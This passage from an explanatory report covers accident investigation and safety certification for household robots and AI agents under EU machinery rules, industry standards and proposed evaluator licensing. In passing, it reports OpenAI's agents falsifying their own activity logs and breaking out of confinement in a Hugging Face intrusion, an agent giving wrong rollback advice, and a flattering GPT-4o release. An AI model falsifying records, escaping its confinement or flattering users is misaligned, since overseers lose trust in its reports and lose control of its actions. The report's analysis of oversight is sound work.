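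Investigators would gather information, analyse the facts, draw conclusions and, if necessary, have someone carry out remedies. For the analysis, the team recommends "why-because analysis", in which investigators work backwards from the accident and test each suspected cause by asking whether the outcome would still have happened without it.

Winfield and colleagues give an invented example. Rose, an elderly woman, falls while reaching for a high cupboard, and her care robot fails to call for help. The robot's recorder shows that it kept losing its connection to the hub for her home's sensors, and that its own sensors were giving faulty readings. A cleaner had probably damaged them with disinfectant. The robot had asked aloud for help with the connection, but Rose seems not to have understood the problem. The investigators conclude that the robot did not cause the fall but did fail to raise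 the alarm. They recommend giving the robot a backup connection through the mobile network and having it report connection faults to an engineer instead of to Rose.

A software agent's counterpart to a robot's record of camera images and joint positions would be a log of the user's request, everything the agent read, each command it gave to a tool, the tool's reply and any approval from the user. The log should also identify the versions of the model and its standing instructions. It should be easier to collect than the robot's data because much of it already passes through the developer's servers as text.

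Investigators could also test causes by experiment. Suppose an agent sent a pension statement to a stranger after reading a suspicious email. A developer could rebuild the situation with simulated accounts and run it 100 times with the email and 100 times without it. If the agent sent the statement in 40 runs with the email and in none without it, the email was almost certainly a cause. To run this test, the developer would need to have kept the model the agent was using at the time.

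The log must come from software that the agent cannot alter. Mission Local reports that OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own activity logs in the Hugging Face incident. An agent's account of its actions cannot replace the log, because agents can be wrong. Replit's agent, for example, gave Lemkin the wrong advice about the rollback.

Privacy makes it hard to decide how long to keep the log. A day of records was enough to explain Rose's accident because a neighbour found her that afternoon, but a user may notice a misdirected letter only months later. Keeping every email for a year would create a new hazard, since a thief could steal them all. One compromise is to keep actions, recipients and file names for a long time, and delete the contents sooner unless someone reports a problem. The remaining record would still need protection, because even a file name can reveal a diagnosis.

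Winfield and colleagues also stress that the purpose of an accident investigation is to learn. Aviation investigators keep this work separate from assigning blame so that people will speak openly. An FTC subpoena or a product liability claim has a different purpose, and a company that expects either may write down less. Investigators also need enough independence to examine the company itself. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI let in outside researchers but limited them to an 18-day period, although it had detected irregular activity more than a month before that period ended. The researchers also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, which an air accident investigator would consider a central part of the job.

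## Who certifies, what is certified and when a certificate lapses

Certifiers, unlike accident investigators, examine products before an accident happens, but they examine fewer products than most buyers assume. For most machines sold in Europe, the manufacturer alone carries out the conformity assessment, which is the procedure for showing that a product meets requirements.

### The maker's own declaration

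A company that starts selling the 150 kg household robot in the EU in February 2027 will have to follow the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. It replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. According to DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, there is no transitional phase in which makers can choose between the two laws, although products already on the market can stay there.

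The company assesses the risks and compiles a technical file that describes the robot and its intended use and contains the drawings, risk assessment and test results. If sensor data control an autonomous machine's safety functions, the file also explains what the system can and cannot do and how the company developed and tested it. The company then signs a declaration that the robot meets the legal requirements, attaches the CE mark and keeps the file for at least ten years. No outsider has to read any of this unless an authority asks for it.

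The European Union justifies the arrangement by saying that the manufacturer knows the design best. Small and medium-sized firms also make up about 98% of the machinery sector, and many would struggle to pay for an outside assessment of every product. But a careless company can sign the same declaration as a careful one, and an authority may not open the file until somebody has been hurt.

The declaration is easier to defend when a company follows harmonised standards, which carry a presumption of conformity once the EU's Official Journal has listed them. Companies can use other solutions if their files show that these work. The presumption covers only what the standard covers, so a standard that doesn't address medicine and babies gives no presumption about a robot that puts medicine beside a baby. According to the Machinery Expert Group's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026), the European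 Commission was still preparing its first list of standards for the new regulation in April 2026.

Some home robots may fall outside the regulation, which excludes household appliances for domestic use if the EU's laws on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them. A robot vacuum cleaner probably qualifies as an appliance, but a robot with an arm that fetches tea is harder to classify, and its maker would first need legal advice.

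### When an outside body has to look

The regulation restricts self-assessment by the maker for two lists of products. A product on the first list, Part A, always needs a notified body, which is an independent assessor that a member state has vetted and reported to the Commission. The maker of a product on the second list, Part B, can still assess it alone, but only by fully applying harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

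Household robots are on neither list, but some of their parts are. The examples here are illustrations.

| Part of the robot | List | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network that detects people and triggers the brakes | Part A, if it counts as "self-evolving" | Notified body |
| Ultrasonic sensor that detects people, sold separately | Part B | The maker if it fully applies suitable harmonised standards, otherwise a notified body |
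| Conventional built-in program that limits the speed | Neither | The maker |
| Language model that plans errands and has no safety function | Neither | The maker |

The European Union treats learned safety systems more strictly because they depend on data, are hard to inspect, and act and connect with some independence, which could make harm more likely or more severe. When such a system is built into a robot, the notified body assesses only that system. IBF Solutions reports that since July 2026, AI in a machine no longer counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act merely because of its connection with the Machinery Regulation.

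The last row of the table is troubling because the planning model is the part most likely to leave pills beside a baby, yet nobody outside the company has to examine it. But the model's classification depends on the company's own risk assessment. Under the regulation, a safety function has to serve a protective measure. If the company lists "the model refuses dangerous requests" as a protective measure, the model appears to become a learned safety function and belongs in Part A. The model stays outside Part A if the company relies on a locked medicine cupboard instead.

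That gives companies a reason to build simple protections outside the model, which is good, but also a reason to leave the model's refusals out of the file while still depending on them.

The first row is also disputed. The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", and most neural networks learn before they are sold and stay fixed afterwards. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that fixed networks count as well, because their unpredictability comes from having learned at all. Intertek sells this kind of assessment and would gain from the broad reading. The regulation's preamble supports each reading in part. It exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving", which describes a fixed network, but adds that the exempt software is programmed only to carry out certain automated functions, a description that does not fit such a network.

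IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that four chapters of the Commission's official guide were available by November 2026, on subjects such as cybersecurity and vibration, but that the editors had not yet fully agreed the text on AI safety functions. Less than seven weeks before the law applies, a company with an ordinary fixed person detector therefore cannot be sure whether it needs a notified body, so the cautious course is to use one.

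### How a notified body works

In a type examination, the maker applies to one notified body of its choice and hands over the technical file and a sample product. The assessors check the design against the legal requirements and run tests, or have another laboratory run them. If the product passes, they issue a certificate that identifies the type, the standards the maker applied, any conditions and the expiry date. The maker then declares that each unit it produces matches the certified type.

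A maker can instead have a notified body examine a single machine, which suits one-off equipment, or approve and audit the maker's quality system for design, manufacture and testing. For a quality system, the auditors visit the premises, read the technical file for one model in each category and may make unannounced visits later.

The maker pays the assessor, which creates a conflict of interest that the European Union tries to limit. Notified bodies and their assessment staff may not design, make or sell the products they assess, or give advice about them. An applicant for type examination must declare that it has not also applied to another body, and a body that refuses a certificate must inform the others. A company that fails would therefore find it hard to quietly seek a more lenient assessor. However, the body may publish its evaluation report only if the maker agrees, so buyers can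 find out that a product passed but may not learn how narrowly.

### UL 3300 and the first ISO 13482 certificates

No general federal rule in the United States requires a household robot to have a safety certificate before sale, but retailers and insurers often want a mark from a recognised laboratory. The main American and Canadian standard is UL 3300, which covers robots for service, communication, information, education and entertainment in homes and businesses. Intertek's *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300* presents it as the North American counterpart to the European requirements. UL's certification normally includes repeated factory inspections, which give some evidence that later units match the one the laboratory tested.

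ISO writes standards but leaves it to separate bodies to certify products against them. In 2014, soon after ISO 13482 came out, the Japan Quality Assurance Organization certified Panasonic's Resyone, a care bed with one half that detaches to become a wheelchair, and Cyberdyne exoskeletons that support the wearer's movements.

Both companies could describe exactly what their machine did. A bed that turns into a wheelchair has a few movements, one kind of user and an obvious list of things to test. The early certificates show that assessors can apply ISO 13482 to a robot with a fixed job, but not how they would apply it to a robot that does whatever its owner asks.

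### Changes that end a certificate

A European type-examination certificate lasts at most five years. The maker must tell the notified body about any change that could affect compliance, and each such change needs additional approval. The notified body must also keep up with what engineers generally know and can do (the state of the art), and it can reopen the assessment if this changes. If it withdraws the certificate, the maker must stop putting the product on the market.

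A certificate can therefore lapse even if the product has not changed. If researchers discovered that a common pyjama pattern made a certified detector miss children, that discovery would weaken the evidence on which the certificate was based. This rule would be even more important for agents, because attackers keep inventing new ways to mislead language models.

Somebody other than the maker may also change the robot. The European Union calls a change a "substantial modification" if it meets all of these conditions:

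- It is physical or digital, and happens after the product reaches the market or goes into service.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or new measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Whoever makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's duties and has to assess the product again. The household robot provides some examples.

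| Change | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The maker installs a speech update that it planned before the sale | No, because the maker foresaw it |
| A firm doubles the robot's speed to 2 m/s for a care home, and has to connect a new scanner to the safety controller | Yes. A collision would involve four times the energy, and the safety control system has to change |
| The same firm lets the robot carry knives in a locked box | Probably not. The hazard is new, but the box does not affect the control system or the robot's stability |
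| The owner doubles the speed herself, for her own use, and adds the same scanner | Yes, but private users do not take on the manufacturer's duties |

The European Union expects the original risk assessment to cover software updates that the maker foresees at the time of sale. The robot's control system must also be able to log which versions of the safety software are uploaded to it, and the log must remain available for five years.

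ISO's rule on software altered beyond the maker's stated limits has a lower threshold, because it requires a new risk assessment whether or not the change needs new safeguards. The knives would trigger it because the robot's limits exclude them. The rule also makes no exception for private owners, though they have no legal duty to follow it.

For an agent, the European rule would put most of the work on the developer, which seems right. If a user connects her brokerage account through a connector in the developer's own catalogue, the developer can hardly argue that it did not foresee this. But a company that writes its own connector to the payroll system creates a hazard that the developer could not assess, so the company should have to assess it.

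The Machinery Regulation also requires that the control system of a self-evolving machine not make it act beyond "its defined task and movement space". An agent's permissions could serve as its movement space, but its developer would still have to define a task, which would be difficult for a general-purpose agent.

### Humanoids ahead of their standards

Makers of humanoid robots already face a law without matching standards. In September 2026, Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) summarised a guide for Robot Magazine, according to which five ISO texts relevant to humanoid and legged robots were all still unpublished. ISO 25785-1, the most relevant of them for a humanoid walking around a factory, had no announced publication date. The five included the second edition of ISO 13482, although Intertek's webinar page already refers to an "EN ISO 13482:2026".

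The existing standards do not fit humanoids well because many of them treat cutting the power as a way to make a machine safe. AgriTechTomorrow's *International robotic safety conference 2025* (2026) explains that a robot which balances actively collapses when it loses power. An emergency stop could therefore injure a person beside it. As a rough illustration, a hypothetical 60 kg humanoid whose centre of mass drops by 0.8 m as it falls would release 60 × 9.81 × 0.8 ≈ 470 joules, more than six times the energy of the 150 kg wheeled robot at full speed.

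A maker can wait for the standards or legally sell its robot without them. If it sells without them, it has to show directly that the robot meets the regulation's requirements. It would probably borrow from standards for other machines, run its own fall tests and record why they are adequate. That takes more work and leaves the maker more exposed if an authority disagrees. Waiting is safer for the public, but the maker loses sales and its competitors may not wait.

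Le Fil Robotique notes that the right standard for a humanoid, as for other robots, depends on its use. ISO's working draft *Robotics — Safety requirements* covers requirements common to industrial and service robots. It might eventually reduce duplication between standards, but it currently excludes robots that the existing standards for either group cover.

China and South Korea are building their own arrangements. In February 2026, China's industry ministry released a national system of standards for humanoids, which Robot Today's *Humanoid Robotics Standards HEIS 2026 vs. the International Landscape* describes as the first of its kind. In South Korea, *가전은 놓고 쓰지만 로봇은 돌아다닌다...LG전자, ‘안전 검증’ 나선다* (전, 2026) reports that LG will seek a pilot safety certificate for its home robot CLOiD from a specialist body. LG signed an agreement with the Korea Institute for Robot Industry Advancement in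 November and will help build the evaluation system for the institute's humanoid certification centre.

LG would thus help design the tests that its own robot may undergo. This is hard to avoid in a new field, where robot makers know the most about how their robots fail. But it is a good reason for others, especially people who don't sell robots, to review the tests before anyone relies on the certificate.

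### What a developer can certify today

Developers of software agents can already obtain certificates. A user needs to know whether a certificate covers a company, a version of a model or the agent as she will use it.

The best-known option is ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for AI management systems. Auditors check whether a company has policies, responsibilities and procedures for handling the risks of its AI, and whether it follows them. Certificates normally last three years, with annual audits. Anthropic announced one in January 2025, 21 months before it released Claude Duet. Such a certificate can be valid without containing any finding about an agent that did not exist at the first audit.

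Europe has given a management standard legal weight. IBF Solutions reports that on 14 October 2026 the Official Journal listed the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. It covers AI providers' quality management systems, including what providers do after a product is on the market. A provider that follows the standard is presumed to conform with the parts of the act that the standard covers. Since most shopping and email agents will not count as high-risk, EN 18286 is mainly a source of good practice for them.

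AIUC-1 is a private standard specifically for agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also arranges insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. It combines an audit of the applicant's controls with technical tests of the agent, repeated at least every quarter. An insurer has a strong reason to want accurate tests because it pays for the agent's mistakes, but a company that sells certificates also has a reason to issue them readily.

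The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an initiative on standards for AI agents in early 2026. Its early work concerned security and how an agent proves its identity and its authority to act. NIST writes guidance and does not certify products, but its work on authority could help certifiers, because an assessor can check a permission system much more easily than a model's judgement.

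| Scheme | Organisation | Model version | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes | No | No |
| EN 18286 | Yes | No | No |
| AIUC-1 | Yes | Only as part of the tested agent | Partly, in the configuration tested |
| NIST's agent initiative | No certificate | No certificate | No certificate |

Certificates for organisations do have value. Under the Machinery Regulation, a maker can use an audited quality system instead of a type examination, even for a safety component that relies on machine learning. Approval of a process also remains valid when the product is updated, which is a large advantage for software. But machinery audit teams include someone who knows the technology, and they review an actual product's technical file. A management certificate for an AI company provides less assurance. OpenAI, for example, had a release process when it shipped the flattering version of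 GPT-4o, but that process did not test for flattery.

### Who should be allowed to evaluate

American legislators are debating whether outsiders should examine the most capable models, and who those outsiders should be. In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates objected that the draft was weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

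The other proposals rely more on the government. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three, none of which is law. All three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

The European rules for notified bodies illustrate the purpose of licensing evaluators. Without licensing, a developer could hire an evaluator that lacks the necessary skills, depends on the developer for most of its income or sold it the safeguards being evaluated. The developer could also commission three evaluations and publish only the best. A licensing authority can set conditions to prevent these problems and remove an evaluator that breaks them.

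There are reasonable arguments against strict licensing for evaluators. Few organisations can test a frontier model well, and some of the good ones are small. Strict requirements could leave the work to large auditing firms that handle paperwork well but have little technical skill, or delay evaluations while applicants wait. If the government did the evaluations, developers would not choose their own examiners, but the government would have to recruit people whom AI companies pay very well.

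A light licence for evaluators seems better than none. It could begin with the European safeguards that are easiest to adopt, such as independence from the developer, a ban on advising the companies they evaluate, and a duty to report failed evaluations to other evaluators. None of these requires agreement on how to test a model. A licence should also guarantee access, since even the best evaluator can do little if it has to agree to leave out important questions, as OpenAI's outside researchers did after the Hugging Face intrusion.

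### The model or the deployment

If a competent, independent assessor is available, it could certify either the underlying model or one bounded deployment, such as an agent that pays household bills within fixed permissions.

Certifying the model itself would avoid duplicated work. Thousands of products may run on the same model, and each company would otherwise have to investigate separately whether it deceives users or helps with fraud. The developer is also better able to investigate, because it has the model's weights and training records, which the maker of a shopping agent has never seen. Some dangers are also present wherever the model runs. For example, a model that can break into computer networks is a concern in a bill-paying app as well as in a laboratory.

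The argument for certifying the deployment rather than the model is that harm depends on what the agent can reach. A model that can only suggest recipes is nearly harmless, but the same model could ruin someone if it had access to her savings. An assessor of the bare model would have to imagine every tool that anyone might attach to it. Khlaaf's operating domains rest on the same reasoning. Users also want to know about the deployment, for example whether this agent could empty their accounts.

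Frequent updates are a strong reason not to rely on a certificate for the model. Suppose a developer releases a new model every two months and an assessor needs three months to examine one. By the time the first certificate is issued, the second model has already replaced the one the assessor examined. A European machinery certificate can last five years, and the developer would release 30 models in that time.

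A deployment certificate can stay valid through most of these releases if the assessor assumes that the model will do the worst thing its permissions allow. For the bill-paying agent, she checks that no sequence of commands can spend more than £100, write to anyone outside the approved list or permanently delete a file. If she is right, the finding holds for all 30 models, because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves. The certificate would need to change only when somebody alters the permissions or the software that enforces them.

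| Change | Certificate for the model | Certificate for the deployment |
|---|---|---|
| The developer replaces the model | Lapses | Stands for the enforced limits; claims about judgement need new tests |
| The user connects an account outside the certified scope | Stands, but covers none of the new risk | Lapses |
| The developer rewrites the software that enforces the spending cap | Stands | Needs a new assessment |
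| Attackers find a new way to mislead the model | Needs a review | Needs a review only where a claim depends on the model |

Claims about judgement, such as which approved recipients may see a diagnosis, are harder to certify because the assessor has to test how well each model handles private information. She and the developer could agree on a set of tests in advance, and the developer could then switch to any model that passes. Medical regulation has a similar arrangement. Final guidance issued by the US Food and Drug Administration in 2024 describes how the maker of an AI-enabled device can have a plan for future changes approved together with the device, and then make those changes without a new application.

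However, a developer who submits enough models may get an unsafe one certified by chance. Suppose the pass mark is 3,000 tasks without a serious mistake. A model that makes one such mistake per 1,000 tasks has about a 5% chance of passing. If the developer submits 30 such models, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95<sup>30</sup>, or about 79%. The assessor should therefore count failed attempts too. She also has to keep the tasks secret and replace them regularly, because otherwise the developer will end up, deliberately or not, tailoring models to her test.

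Even the pessimistic assessor's certificate depends on the agent being unable to defeat the software that confines it. That was a safe assumption for a weak model, but after the Hugging Face intrusion it is no longer safe for a strong one. A deployment certificate should therefore state the most capable model the barriers have withstood in testing, as measured, for example, by its score on a standard hacking test. A new model that scored lower could replace the old one freely, but one that scored higher would suspend the certificate until somebody had tested the barriers again. The deployment's assessor therefore needs test results for the model, and a licensed evaluator could produce these once for use by all the products that run on it.
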